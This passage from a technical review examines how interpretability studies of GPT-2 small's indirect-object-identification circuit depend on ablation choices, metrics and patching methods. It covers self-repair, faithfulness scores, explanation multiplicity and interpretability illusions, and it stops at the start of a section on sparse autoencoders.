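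Backup heads and negative heads are both cases of self-repair, where later components offset the loss of an earlier one. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) explains the behavior of head 10.7, a negative head, on all kinds of text. Given "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict "love", because it has already appeared. Head 10.7 then attends back to "love" and lowers its logit, which leaves more probability for "war".

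Suppressing a repeated word usually improves the model's predictions, but in IOI the repeated word is the right answer. The name movers predict "Mary", so head 10.7 attends to "Mary" and suppresses it. Without the name movers, it suppresses "Mary" much less, and the logit of "Mary" recovers. McDougall and colleagues attributed 39 percent of the self-repair in IOI to the two negative heads. The backup heads instead attend more to a name when the name movers stop copying it.

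McDougall and colleagues tested their explanation by removing everything head 10.7 did on web text except copy suppression. This preserved 76.9 percent of the head's effect on the model's predictions. The head's weights also support the explanation. For 84.7 percent of the vocabulary, attending to a token makes it one of the ten tokens the head suppresses most. The head appears harmful in IOI but has a useful general role, which nobody could have seen from IOI prompts alone.

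It is less clear why self-repair exists. Wang and colleagues suggested that dropout during training might lead models to develop backup heads. Dropout may encourage self-repair, but it evidently isn't required. McDougall and colleagues also found copy suppression, though weaker, in Pythia models, which were trained without dropout. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports the backup response there too. As the researchers removed ten heads from Pythia-410M one at a time, the backup response increased and copy suppression fell almost to zero.

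A newer disagreement is over whether anything switches on at all. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that ablation is too coarse to tell, because it compares only two states. Instead of deleting a signal, they varied its strength λ from 1 (normal) through 0 (removed) to −1 (the value from a prompt with the opposite answer), and measured how much a later component contributed to the answer:

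contribution = baseline + γλ

If a component switches on only when the signal is lost, its contribution should stay flat as the signal weakens and then jump. A straight line with a negative slope γ means that the component always offsets the signal in proportion to the signal's strength, and that ablation only makes this visible. Most of the evidence comes from true-or-false questions in four larger models, where 68 of 81 downstream components had a reliable slope. In the IOI circuit, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach followed a straight line, all with a negative slope.

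Some of Gong and colleagues' measurements fit this account, although they describe the backup heads as dormant. These heads already contributed 0.57 in the intact model, and their response grew as more name movers were removed. But three of the ten heads that Ahmad and colleagues tested did not follow the line, so a single rule may not cover the whole circuit.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

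A circuit can give the right answer and still leave out parts that the model uses, as the backup heads show. Wang and colleagues therefore proposed three criteria. Let M be the full model, C the circuit, and F the mean logit difference. They measured F(C) by ablating every head outside the circuit. C∖K means the circuit with a set of heads K also removed.

Faithfulness asks whether the circuit performs as well as the model:

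faithfulness gap = |F(M) − F(C)|

The gap was 0.46. Since F(M) is 3.56, this puts the circuit at 3.10, or 87 percent of the model's logit difference.

Completeness asks whether the circuit and the model still behave alike after the same heads are removed from both:

incompleteness score = |F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)|

When the same components K are removed from both the circuit and the full model, the difference in their performance should be small for every possible K. Suppose a model contains two separate circuits, each able to do the task, and a researcher finds only one. That circuit is perfectly faithful. But if K is the whole circuit, the researcher has nothing left, while the model can still do the task with the other circuit, so the difference is large.

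Minimality asks whether each head v is needed. For every head there should be some set K that makes this score large:

minimality score = |F(C∖(K ∪ {v})) − F(C∖K)|

(The main text of the paper prints this formula incorrectly. The version here comes from a figure caption and matches the reported scores.)

A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, so Wang and colleagues could test completeness on only a few. The incompleteness score was small for ten random sets and for each class of heads. They then built sets one head at a time, choosing heads to maximize the score, which reached 3.09. One of these sets combined name movers 9.6 and 9.9 with induction heads 5.5 and 5.8 and previous-token head 2.2. Wang and colleagues could not say what such mixtures revealed about the circuit's missing parts.

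The circuit alone reproduces 87 percent of the model's logit difference of 3.56, which is fairly good. After the worst removal, the circuit and the model differ by 3.09, which is very bad. By coincidence, this is also 87 percent of 3.56.

In the minimality test, every head changed the logit difference by at least 1 percent of 3.56 for some K, but the scores vary widely. Removing head 0.1 after the other two duplicate-token heads lowers the logit difference from 1.90 to 0.60, a score of 37 percent. Backup heads 9.0 and 11.9 barely pass, with a change from 0.45 to 0.41. The formula uses the absolute value of the change, so a head can also pass if removing it raises the logit difference. Removing head 9.6 after the other two name movers raises it from 1.91 to 2.11, and this counts as evidence that the head is needed.

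The same appendix table lists a logit difference of 2.62 for the intact circuit, which would be 74 percent of the model's rather than 87 percent. The paper doesn't explain the discrepancy, so getting 2.6 in a replication doesn't necessarily mean the code is wrong.

### The naive circuit

As a baseline, Wang and colleagues tested a naive circuit of 13 heads. It has the name movers, S-inhibition heads and previous-token heads, plus two duplicate-token and two induction heads, but no backup or negative heads. Its faithfulness gap was 0.1, compared with 0.46 for the full circuit.

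By faithfulness alone, then, the naive circuit is at least as good, perhaps partly because it leaves out two heads that lower the score. The two circuits differ in completeness. When Wang and colleagues removed random sets or whole classes of heads, the model did much better than the naive circuit, because the model still had its backup heads. But when they searched for the worst possible set to remove, both circuits did about equally badly.

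Gong and colleagues retested completeness by removing only the three name movers and comparing how much the logit difference changed in the circuit and in the model. The two changes differed by 0.47 for a circuit without the backups and by 0.30 for the documented circuit. When they added the eight heads their method ranked highest to the circuit without backups, the difference fell to 0.24. Adding eight random heads instead gave a difference of 0.50.

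A competing selection method did even better, at 0.18, but removing the heads it chose had quite different effects from removing the documented backups. Matching a single number therefore doesn't show that a method found the right heads.

### Prompts on which the model fails

If the model finds the answer by eliminating the repeated name, repeating both names should lead to more errors. Wang and colleagues tested this by adding a sentence about the indirect object, as in "Mary and John went to the store. Mary was tired. John gave a drink to". The extra sentence in the control prompts was about the subject.

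| Prompts | Logit difference | Probability of the right name | Prefers the wrong name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.55 | 49% | 0.7% |
| Subject mentioned again (control) | 3.64 | 59% | 0.4% |
| Indirect object mentioned again | 1.23 | 36% | 23.4% |

The control rules out the extra sentence itself as the cause. The result confirms a prediction made from the circuit, though Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have found these prompts without knowing the circuit. The model still gets more than three-quarters of the prompts right, which elimination alone wouldn't explain.

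An explanation of GPT-2 small should also explain its mistakes, so the ordinary prompts on which it fails are a further test of the circuit. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, ran the model on 100,000 prompts and found 884 on which it preferred the wrong name. Its accuracy was therefore 99.1 percent, close to the original figure. Under mean ablation, the 26-head circuit agreed with the model on 99.5 percent of the prompts that the model got right, but it reproduced only 15.2 percent of the model's errors and gave the right answer on the rest.

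They then searched for what was missing and found that adding 63 combinations of head and position raised the share of errors reproduced on new prompts from 14.2 to 75.1 percent. Random additions with the same structure reached a median of 29 percent.

The circuit had left out, among other things, the effect of the object being given, which should make no difference in the three-step account. Zhang and colleagues took 137 prompts on which only the extended circuit reproduced the model's error. They replaced what the added heads read at the object's position with the corresponding values for "snack", so that in a prompt with "gave a bone to", the heads read the values from "gave a snack to". This restored the right name on 107 of the 137 prompts. Holding the outputs of the S-inhibition heads fixed undid 68 of those corrections, so much of the effect passed through these heads.

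### Why an audit found 80 percent accuracy

*Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (Moghadasi and Ghaderi, 2026) reports that GPT-2 small got 79.7 percent of 300 IOI prompts right. The paper describes this as within the range that Wang and colleagues reported, but they reported 99.3 percent.

The two papers use different criteria for a correct answer. Wang and colleagues compared only the logits of the two names, so the model was right whenever "Mary" had a higher logit than "John". Moghadasi and Ghaderi let the model continue the text and required the first word to be the right name. If the model wrote "the" or "her", it failed, even if "Mary" had a much higher logit than "John". The right name had an average probability of only 49 percent in the original study, so another word can be expected to come first sometimes.

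Most of the failures came from prompts in which someone gave "the keys" to someone. The model failed on 42 of these 45 prompts, but on only 19 of the other 255. The audit doesn't list the wrong answers, but the cause is probably that "the keys to" often leads into "the", as in "the keys to the house". If so, most of these failures would have little to do with choosing between names. Scoring the same 300 prompts both ways would show whether this explanation is right.

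The audit used a sparse autoencoder to look for internal signs of failure. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that re-expresses a model's internal values as a large set of features, few of which are active at once. The feature most strongly associated with failure was labeled "cryptographic keys", which suggests a neat explanation, that the wrong meaning of "keys" disrupts the circuit.

Moghadasi and Ghaderi tested this explanation, which was based on a correlation, and rejected it. In the first causal test, removing the feature did not help; accuracy on the "keys" prompts fell from 6.7 to 4.4 percent. When they regenerated the prompts with five random seeds, "the keys" failed at least 75 percent of the time in every run, but this feature ranked first in only one. The raw internal values predicted failure as well as the top 100 features did.

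### IOI in a one-layer model

GPT-2 small may use far more heads than the task requires. In *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, Adhikari (2025) trained tiny transformers on a symbolic version of the task and found that a one-layer model with two heads solved it perfectly, without MLPs or layer normalisation.

With a single head, the model narrowed the answer down to the two names in the prompt but gave each a probability of about 50 percent. With two, the heads divided the work:

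Head 1: right name + wrong name

Head 2: right name − wrong name

Adding the outputs cancels the wrong name and doubles the right one. This description is idealised, because the second head also wrote partly in the direction of the sum. Without information about position, the two-head model reached only about 70 percent accuracy.

Adhikari also trained a two-layer model with one head per layer. Removing the first head's output from the second head's queries lowered accuracy by about 100 percentage points, compared with 93 for the values and 27 for the keys. The paper's abstract attributes the connection mainly to queries and keys, but by these numbers the values matter much more than the keys.

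The task is much simpler than the original. Every sequence consists of a start marker, two names, a repeat of one of them, and an end marker. There are six names, no verbs or objects, and no other words to predict. The model trained on all 60 possible sequences in every batch, so its perfect score doesn't measure how well it handles sequences it hasn't seen. Adhikari suggests that GPT-2's circuit may be so elaborate because the model has many other tasks to perform. That is plausible, but the tiny models also don't have to handle varied sentence lengths and grammar, and the study didn't test which of these differences would require a larger circuit.

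## How IOI results change with the measuring method

Wang and colleagues measured a score of 87 percent for the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small by switching off the heads outside the circuit in one particular way. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) kept the same circuit but changed how they switched off the rest. Under one reasonable method, the typical score was well over 100 percent.

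### Six choices in an ablation test

According to Miller and colleagues, six choices define an ablation test of a circuit:

| Choice | Options | Wang and colleagues' test |
|---|---|---|
| Granularity | Layers, heads and MLPs, neurons, or sparse features | Heads |
| Component type | Nodes, edges or branches | Nodes |
| Replacement value | Zero, mean, a value from another prompt, or noise | Mean over three-name prompts |
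| Token positions | All positions, or only those the circuit doesn't list | Only those the circuit doesn't list |
| Direction | Remove the signal from a clean run, or restore it in a corrupted run | Remove |
| Set | The circuit, or everything outside it | Everything outside it |

A node is a whole component, such as an attention head, and its output goes to every later component. An edge is the connection between two components, so replacing the value on an edge directly changes the input to the later component only. A branch is a complete path from input to output. Branches allow the strictest tests, such as Redwood's causal scrubbing, but their number grows exponentially with the number of layers.

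What counts as a good result depends on the direction of patching and which components are patched. On a clean prompt, replacing everything outside the circuit should leave performance intact, and replacing the circuit should destroy it. On a corrupted prompt, restoring the circuit's clean values should bring back the right answer, and restoring everything else should not.

Two of these tests measure whether the circuit is enough by itself. Replacing everything outside the circuit in a clean run is the stricter test, because when the circuit's values are instead restored in a corrupted run, the clean signal can travel onward through components outside the circuit. Miller and colleagues compared seven earlier studies and found that no two made all six choices the same way.

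### How far the IOI score moves

Wang and colleagues described their circuit as a set of connections at particular token positions, but they tested it by ablating whole heads. When Miller and colleagues ablated edges instead, the score rose substantially. When they also used the circuit's own token positions, which matches the original description most closely, the median score was well over 100 percent, meaning that the gap between the right and wrong names was larger in the circuit's output than in the full model's.

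The edge test removes more than the node test because it also cuts non-circuit connections between circuit heads. Its higher score suggests that some of those connections normally reduce the logit difference.

Other changes also moved the score:

| Change to the test | Effect on the IOI score |
|---|---|
| Use values from a single three-name prompt instead of the mean | Lower (statistically clear for nodes, with p = 0.00001, but not for edges) |
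| Ablate at every token position | Lower |
| Compute the mean over more three-name prompts | Higher |
| Use only prompts that name the subject first ("John and Mary … John") | Higher than for prompts that name the subject second |
| Compute a percentage for each prompt, then average | Substantially higher |

The last row concerns only the order of averaging and dividing. Suppose the full model has logit differences of 5.0 and 0.5 on two prompts, and the circuit has 4.0 and 1.0. Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences before dividing, which here gives 2.5 / 2.75, or 91 percent. Computing a percentage for each prompt first gives 80 and 200 percent, which average to 140 percent.

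The score also varies widely between prompts. Scores for the middle half of the prompts spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of percent. This can happen when the full model barely prefers one name over the other, because the score divides by that preference. An average near 100 percent can therefore hide large errors in both directions. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) searched for the inputs on which the circuit and the model differ most, and found that the IOI circuit fails to match the model even on some ordinary prompts from the original task.

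### Why the replacement value changes the right answer

Miller and colleagues argue that the replacement value partly determines what task the circuit has to do, so two methods can disagree without either being wrong. Their clearest example is a tiny transformer compiled from a program that computes what share of the characters so far are "x". One of its edges carries only information about token positions, which is the same for every input. Replacing the value on this edge with one from another prompt changes nothing, so the edge seems unnecessary, but replacing it with zero removes the position information and the model fails.

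Each circuit is correct for its own test. Earlier researchers searched for the circuit by replacing activations with values from other prompts, but compared the results with the circuit that zero ablation requires, so all three of their search algorithms seemed to make mistakes. When Miller and colleagues instead used the circuit that matched the search method, and adapted two of the algorithms to work on edges, all three recovered it perfectly.

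On IOI, zero ablation suits a researcher who wants the circuit to include the decision to output a name at all, while mean ablation suits one who takes that decision as given and studies how the model chooses between the names. A reader of the accompanying blog post, *transformer circuit faithfulness metrics are not robust*, pointed out that this advice depends on the dataset used to compute the mean. An average over general web text would remove the expectation of a name about as well as zeros do, so a description of mean ablation is incomplete without the dataset.

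### Earlier evidence from activation patching

The search for individual heads is just as sensitive to the measuring method, as Zhang and Nanda showed in 2023. In their main experiments, they corrupted the second "John" and missed most of the name movers. When they corrupted the first "John" and "Mary" instead, almost every technique found all three name movers. Corrupting the second "John" changes which of the two names is the answer, while corrupting the first mentions changes the names that the heads copy.

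Whether a head is detected can also depend on the metric. Zhang and Nanda detected the negative head 11.10 with the logit difference but not with probability. In the corrupted run, "Mary" had a probability of only 0.03, so no patch could lower it by more than that. The head's effect was −0.022, which did not reach the detection threshold of −0.027 (two standard deviations of 0.015 below a mean of 0.003). When they corrupted the prompt with three unrelated names, the probability of "Mary" fell to 0.0005, and they detected both negative heads with the logit difference but neither with probability.

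Adding noise to the second "John" reduced the name movers' average attention to "Mary" from 0.58 to 0.26, close to the 0.21 they gave the first "John". Zhang and Nanda then restored the values of the S-inhibition heads, which normally reduce the name movers' attention to the repeated name. This brought the normalised score to 1.04 when they had corrupted the prompt by swapping names, but only to 0.49 when they had added noise. The same heads could therefore seem to explain all of the behaviour or about half of it, depending on how the prompt was corrupted. Zhang and Nanda recommend swapping names and measuring the logit difference.

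### 15,840 ways to analyse one task

In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) varied seven analysis choices together and measured how often two defensible analyses of IOI in GPT-2 small would lead to different statements about the model. The study was motivated by the EU AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to document the general logic of those systems. A circuit is poor evidence for such documentation if a second analyst would submit an incompatible description.

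Mahale fixed the analysis plan before the main run and took every setting from published implementations. The analysis varied the method of scoring edges, the replacement value, the corrupted prompts, the metric, the size threshold, the prompt variant and the random seed. One of the seven scoring methods crashed every time, which left 15,840 combinations of settings. In 8,279 of these, no circuit passed the threshold, and the other 7,561 produced a claim. The share without a circuit was 0.3 percent for one metric and 78 percent for another, so the four metrics don't count equally in the totals.

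A fixed program turned each circuit into a short statement about which layers it mostly occupies and how large it is, such as "early layers, distributed". Mahale then computed the flip rate, which is the probability that two different settings give different statements:

flip rate = 1 − [sum of n(n − 1) over all statements] / [N(N − 1)]

Here N is the number of settings and n is the number that give a particular claim. Suppose 100 analyses produce three claims, with 50 for early layers, 30 for late layers and 20 for middle layers. Of the 4,950 possible pairs of analyses, 1,225 + 435 + 190 = 1,850 agree and the other 3,100 differ, so the flip rate is 63 percent. If 80 analyses agreed and the rest split ten and ten, the flip rate would still be 34 percent. The highest possible rate is about 67 percent with three claims and 89 percent with nine.

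Mahale's analyses produced nine statements, with a flip rate of 73.2 percent. The most common, "early layers, distributed", accounted for 41 percent of the settings, and "late layers, sparse" for 28 percent. Fixing one choice at a time helped only a little, except for the metric:

| Choice held fixed | Flip rate |
|---|---|
| None | 73.2% |
| Random seed | 73.1% |
| Prompt variant | 72.3% |
| Corrupted prompts | 70.9% |
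| Size threshold | 70.7% |
| Method of scoring edges | 70.2% |
| Replacement value | 70.1% |
| Metric | 59.4% |

The circuits shared few edges. Mahale measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of edges in both divided by the number in at least one of them, and the median pair had an overlap of 4 percent.

### How much of the disagreement is about size

Mahale's circuits ranged from 10 to 10,000 edges, out of 32,491 in the model. A third had 10 edges and over a quarter had 10,000. This spread in size affects both headline numbers. The statement includes a size class, so it always differs between a very small and a very large circuit. Such circuits also can't overlap much: if a 10-edge circuit lies entirely inside a 10,000-edge one, their overlap is 0.1 percent. Based on the sizes Mahale lists, about 47 percent of all pairs could not overlap by more than 4 percent even if the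 larger circuit contained the smaller one. The median overlap is therefore weak evidence that the analyses found unrelated mechanisms.

Mahale also reports a fairer comparison, between circuits of equal size only. The flip rate falls to 0.27, meaning analysts would still disagree about which layers matter in that share of pairs. The rate for randomly chosen edges is 0.42, so the discovered circuits do carry information about the model. Also removing size from the statement hardly changes the result.

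That 27 percent is an average, and the flip rate varied widely with circuit size. When the statement included size, the rate was 45 percent for 10-edge circuits and zero for circuits of 5,000 edges or more. Between 500 and 2,000 edges, the discovered circuits were less consistent than random ones. The consistency of random circuits of that size means little, though, because they spread over nearly all the model's components and so almost always give the same statement.

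The study covers one model and one task, so the 73 percent figure can't be generalized to interpretability as a whole. Mahale had planned a replication on Pythia-160M but had not yet run it.

### Variation between prompts and between explanations

Fixing the seed, which selects the sample of prompts, barely changed Mahale's flip rate. But the choice of prompts can still affect results when everything else stays the same. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) measured the exact effect of each edge on single IOI prompts in GPT-2 small. The standard deviation across prompts was often close to half the mean. For edge attribution patching, a common gradient-based estimate of these effects, it was often larger than the mean.

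Méloux and colleagues then drew 100 new samples from the same prompts, with replacement, and used each sample to search for a circuit. Across three models and three tasks, the circuits had an average overlap of 0.56. The average was 0.79 with newly generated prompts and 0.80 with paraphrases. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its overlap under resampling exceeds 0.8.

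Their most dramatic IOI result deserves less weight because analysts would have had reason to reject all the circuits involved. In Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, changing the settings reduced the overlap with a typical circuit to 0.07. But these circuits had sizes of only 3 to 12, and their outputs differed from the model's on at least 69 percent of prompts.

More data can reduce sampling noise, but it can't single out one explanation if several are equally good. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, an earlier paper from the same group, gives an extreme example. A network with two hidden layers of three neurons had learned XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. It contained 85 circuits that did the task perfectly, with an average of 536 possible logic-gate interpretations each. The median number of interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons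 to five.

However, networks that learned several logic functions at once had fewer explanations for each function, an effect that held up to about four functions. Language models learn many tasks, so the counts from toy networks may overstate the problem for them. Méloux and colleagues also caution that unstable circuits are consistent with several equally good explanations but don't prove that such explanations exist.

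### Comparing and ranking circuits

Two circuits can appear similar or different depending on how researchers compare them. In *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, Sheng and Fu (2026) trained transformers to predict steps in simple logical proofs and extracted circuits from ordinary models and from models with most weights set to zero. The overlap was low, and sometimes close to chance, when they compared groups of edges, but high when they compared the ten highest-scoring heads.

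Much of that high overlap came from ties. If many heads have the same score and the program always breaks ties in the same order, it will pick the same heads in both models. The overlap fell sharply when Sheng and Fu broke ties at random. Some relative results were more stable, such as the ranking of training conditions by circuit size, which stayed the same when they re-extracted their most compact circuits.

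A faithfulness score can also favour the wrong circuit. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, started from the published IOI circuit, which has 963 edges in their format, and swapped some of its edges for others to make alternatives of equal size. They scored each circuit by how closely its output probabilities matched the model's, then checked on new prompts how often it gave the model's answer. The table shows how often the score preferred the circuit that did worse on the new prompts:

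| Replacement value used for scoring | Two altered circuits | Published circuit and an altered one |
|---|---|---|
| From other prompts | 6.1% | 4.4% |
| Mean | 24.7% | 33.9% |
| Zero | 19.5% | 3.9% |

The check on new prompts always used values from other prompts, so the higher rates for mean and zero ablation partly reflect a mismatch between the two tests. The errors in the first row were mostly small. Across the four language-model tasks, picking the wrong circuit lost a median of 1 percentage point when both tests used values from other prompts. Wrong picks were more common among circuits from four automated search methods, where the worse of two candidates got the better score in 13 to 24 percent of pairs.

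Geng and colleagues attribute these errors partly to the ablation itself, which gives the remaining heads inputs they would never normally receive and disrupts some circuits more than others. In 96 of 100 selected cases, they corrected the ranking by restoring some of the model's normal signals, and the correction held on new prompts. They tried up to 50 restorations per case, so the result shows that a suitable restoration usually exists, but it doesn't show that most restorations would work.

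### Whether different circuits do the same computation

Low overlap would matter much less if the circuits were interchangeable. A model may carry the same information along several routes, and a search that needs only one may find a different one each time.

The best evidence for this is in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* by Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026). They used a copying task in which the model sees a sequence such as A B C D, then some other tokens, then A B C, and has to predict D. They extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models, using common tokens for some and rarer ones for others. In the largest model, only 21 to 27 percent of edges appeared in all three circuits extracted for the same range of token frequencies. Yet across the five models, circuits were about as accurate on the prompts used for another extraction as on their own, with ratios from 0.990 to 1.017.

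Edges that appeared in at least three of the five frequency conditions were enough for almost full accuracy in every model but the smallest. As a positive control, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to use two different rules, confirmed by ablation that the rules relied on different components, and found that their method detected the difference. Their negative result on copying is therefore unlikely to come from a method that can't detect differences at all.

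Mahale, by contrast, found that pairs of IOI circuits were both right or both wrong on 60 percent of prompts, hardly more than their accuracies would produce by chance. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.015. Mahale concludes that the circuits can't be interchangeable.

That conclusion is sound for the whole collection but less informative about good circuits. Accuracy ranged from 0.51 to 0.95 depending on circuit size. If accuracy measures the choice between two names, 0.51 is little better than chance, and disagreement between circuits at that level is expected. At the upper end, raw agreement reached 92 percent but kappa was still low, which means even accurate circuits made their few errors on different prompts.

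Bayat Makou and colleagues mainly used one search method with fixed settings, while Mahale changed the method, the replacement value and the metric. It is plausible that repeated runs of one good method find interchangeable circuits but different methods don't. Researchers could test this on IOI by comparing the outputs of well-performing circuits of similar size on the same new prompts.

### What "87 percent faithful" means

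In the original result, the circuit's average logit difference is 87 percent of the full model's under the settings in the middle column of the table below. This is not the share of the computation that the circuit explains, or the share of prompts on which it gives the model's answer. Geng and colleagues' version of the circuit gave the model's answer on 99 percent of prompts when they ablated edges by substituting values from other prompts.

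A replicator should first copy the choices in the middle column, then change them one at a time:

| Choice | Copy to reproduce 87 percent | Then try |
|---|---|---|
| Components | Whole heads, with MLPs left running | Edges |
| Replacement value | Mean for each template, from about seven three-name prompts | A larger sample, then values from single prompts |
| Positions | Keep circuit heads only at their listed positions | Keep them at all positions, then ablate at all positions |
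| Prompts | All 15 templates and both name orders | Each name order separately, and new samples |
| Score | Average the logit differences, then divide | The spread across prompts, the worst prompts and agreement with the model's answers |

Testing edges instead of whole components raised the score for IOI, but it can lower the score on other tasks. In Bayat Makou and colleagues' copying task, keeping whole components instead of only the selected edges raised the accuracy of the shared core by up to 85 percentage points. A replicator therefore can't rely on a standard correction and has to run both tests.

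Repeating an automated search on several samples and keeping the edges that most runs select also helps. In the copying task, this raised accuracy by about 5 percentage points. If the researcher then scores the result against the published IOI circuit, the search and the published circuit should be based on the same kind of ablation. Otherwise the method may score lower for omitting a head that its own test did not show to be important.

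## Methods that find a mechanism where there is none

Measuring how often a method reports a mechanism that doesn't exist requires negative controls. Repeating the IOI analysis doesn't provide one, because GPT-2 small does have a mechanism for that task. Between 2023 and 2025, three groups ran methods in cases where they had good reason to expect no mechanism, and all three got positive results.

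### Patching a direction through an inactive pathway

Activation patching usually replaces a component's whole output, which may contain hundreds of values. Researchers also patch single directions in that output, because a piece of information, such as which name came first, may occupy only one direction. Distributed alignment search (DAS) uses gradient descent to adjust a direction until patching it changes the model's answer in the intended way.

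*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that such a patch can work even when the model doesn't normally use the direction. Suppose a component produces two numbers, x and y. The value of x differs between prompts, but no later part of the network uses it. The value of y can change the answer, but it is 0 on every real prompt. Prompt A gives (−1, 0) and prompt B gives (1, 0).

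Patching x from A into B has no effect, because nothing reads x. Patching y replaces 0 with 0. But patching along the diagonal between the two axes takes the sum of the numbers from A and keeps their difference from B:

x + y = −1

x − y = 1

The solution is x = 0 and y = −1. The patch gives y a value it never has on real prompts, and the answer changes. Makelov and colleagues call x causally disconnected and y dormant.

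MLP layers have many dimensions in which this can happen. In GPT-2 small, each MLP layer has 3,072 neurons but writes only 768 numbers to the residual stream, so at least three quarters of the dimensions of its neuron activations are disconnected from the layer's output.

Makelov and colleagues used DAS to look for the position signal that the S-inhibition heads send to the name movers in IOI. They searched the residual stream after layer 8, which carries the signal, and the layer-8 MLP, which Wang and colleagues had found to contribute little. In the table, a fall of 100 percent means that the average logit difference dropped to zero:

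| What they patched | Fall in logit difference | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
| Direction found in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Direction found in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without the part that name movers don't read | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Patching a single direction in the MLP removed almost half of the logit difference, although patching the whole MLP slightly increased it. Most of the effect vanished when the patch left out the direction's disconnected part, which has no effect by itself. In the residual stream, all three kinds of patch had similar effects.

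The test prompts used new names, objects and sentence templates, so overfitting doesn't explain the MLP result. Makelov and colleagues also repeated the search with random weights in the MLP, adding the resulting change to the real layer's output, and found a direction with an even larger effect. Random weights encode nothing learned about names, so this effect must come from the layer's position between the two groups of heads.

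### The reply from the developers of DAS

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, objected to calling this an illusion. They argued that removing the disconnected part can also make a genuine direction look false. Their example was a small network from the original paper, with three hidden values and one output:

hidden values = (input, 0, input)

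output = 2 × second value + third value

The third value carries the input to the output. If the input is 1, patching in the third value from a run with input 5 changes the output to 5. When Wu and colleagues removed the disconnected part of this direction, the patch raised the output only to 1.8, a fifth of the original change.

That number depends on whether the remaining vector, which is shorter than 1, is rescaled to length 1. Wu and colleagues patched along it without rescaling. With rescaling, which the original paper's definition of patching requires, the output is 5 and the whole effect survives. Rescaling therefore makes the loss smaller, not larger as Wu and colleagues state in a footnote. The misleading direction in this network, an equal mix of the first two values, also gives 5. The test can't separate the two directions here because a network with one output has only one connected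 direction. This is a weakness of the example more than of the test on GPT-2, where the MLP writes 768 values.

Wu and colleagues' second objection was that flipping 4.2 percent of answers is a failure by the usual standard for DAS, so nobody should have accepted the MLP direction. They also criticised the use of the logit difference, which halves if the probability of the right name falls from 50.5 to 50.25 percent, with the rest on the wrong name, even though the answer stays the same. Makelov and colleagues had argued that several components share the signal in IOI, so one that accounts for half of the logit difference matters even if it rarely flips the answer on its own.

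The two groups agreed on the measurements. When Wu and colleagues reran the experiment, they flipped about 4 percent of answers by patching in the MLP and 70 percent by patching in the residual stream. The groups disagreed about whether the MLP has no role or contains two real signals that normally cancel. Makelov and colleagues conceded that patching alone can't rule out cancellation, but thought it unlikely because the effect also appeared with random weights. This is a good argument, because there is no reason to expect two meaningful signals in random weights.

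The simplest safeguard when replicating such a result is to patch the whole component as well as the direction. Makelov and colleagues also recommend searching in the residual stream, because no earlier component can bypass it.

### Maps flexible enough to fit almost any algorithm

DAS can only rotate a layer's activations to find a direction. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) asked what happens if the search can use more complicated functions.

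They tested a simple algorithm for IOI, which first works out whether the names come in the order ABAB or ABBA and then picks the right name. To test whether a network implements it, a researcher trains an invertible map that converts a layer's activations into new coordinates, some of which stand for the order of the names. The test then has four steps:

1. Run the network on two prompts and convert both sets of activations.
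2. Copy the coordinates for name order from the second prompt into the first.
3. Convert the result back and let the network finish.
4. Check whether it gives the same name as the algorithm does after the same swap.

The share of correct answers is the interchange-intervention accuracy. Sutter and colleagues proved that, with no limit on the map, a perfect one exists for any algorithm and any network that meet five assumptions:

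- **Countable inputs.** The possible inputs can be listed, as all finite texts can.
- **No lost information.** Different inputs give different activations in every layer.
- **Reachable outputs.** In every layer, some set of activations produces each possible output.
- **Matching order.** The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to represent the algorithm's steps.
- **Correct answers.** The network solves the task.

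Roughly, the map can recover the whole input from the activations, run the algorithm itself, and choose activations that produce the required output. The network only has to store the input and turn the chosen activations into an answer.

The theorem doesn't cover untrained networks, because they don't solve the task, but the experiments do. On IOI, Sutter and colleagues reached 100 percent with randomly initialised Pythia models of every size they tried, from 31 million to 410 million parameters. Even after full training, only the models with at least 160 million parameters learn the task. In a small untrained network for comparing pairs of inputs, the most complex map scored over 80 percent. One algorithm that copied the first input stayed near 50 percent with every kind of map. Further tests suggest this was because the maps weren't powerful enough.

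Restricting the maps to linear ones restored much of the contrast. The 410-million-parameter model began to learn IOI around training step 3,000. An eight-layer non-linear map scored almost perfectly at every step, including before training, while the linear map's score roughly followed the model's accuracy. But preferring linear maps amounts to assuming that networks store information linearly, and Sutter and colleagues could not formally justify that preference. The linear map also sometimes scored higher than the model itself, so it too may have learned part of the task.

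Another check was to test the non-linear map on prompts whose names did not appear in the training prompts, and it scored poorly. Reusing the same names would have hidden this failure, because the map did generalise to new prompts with familiar names. Testing on new names is not sufficient for every method, though, since Makelov and colleagues' misleading direction passed that test.

### Sparse autoencoders on random networks

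A sparse autoencoder learns a large dictionary of directions, called features, in a model's activations. Researchers train it to reconstruct the activations accurately from a few active features, hoping that each feature will match one concept.

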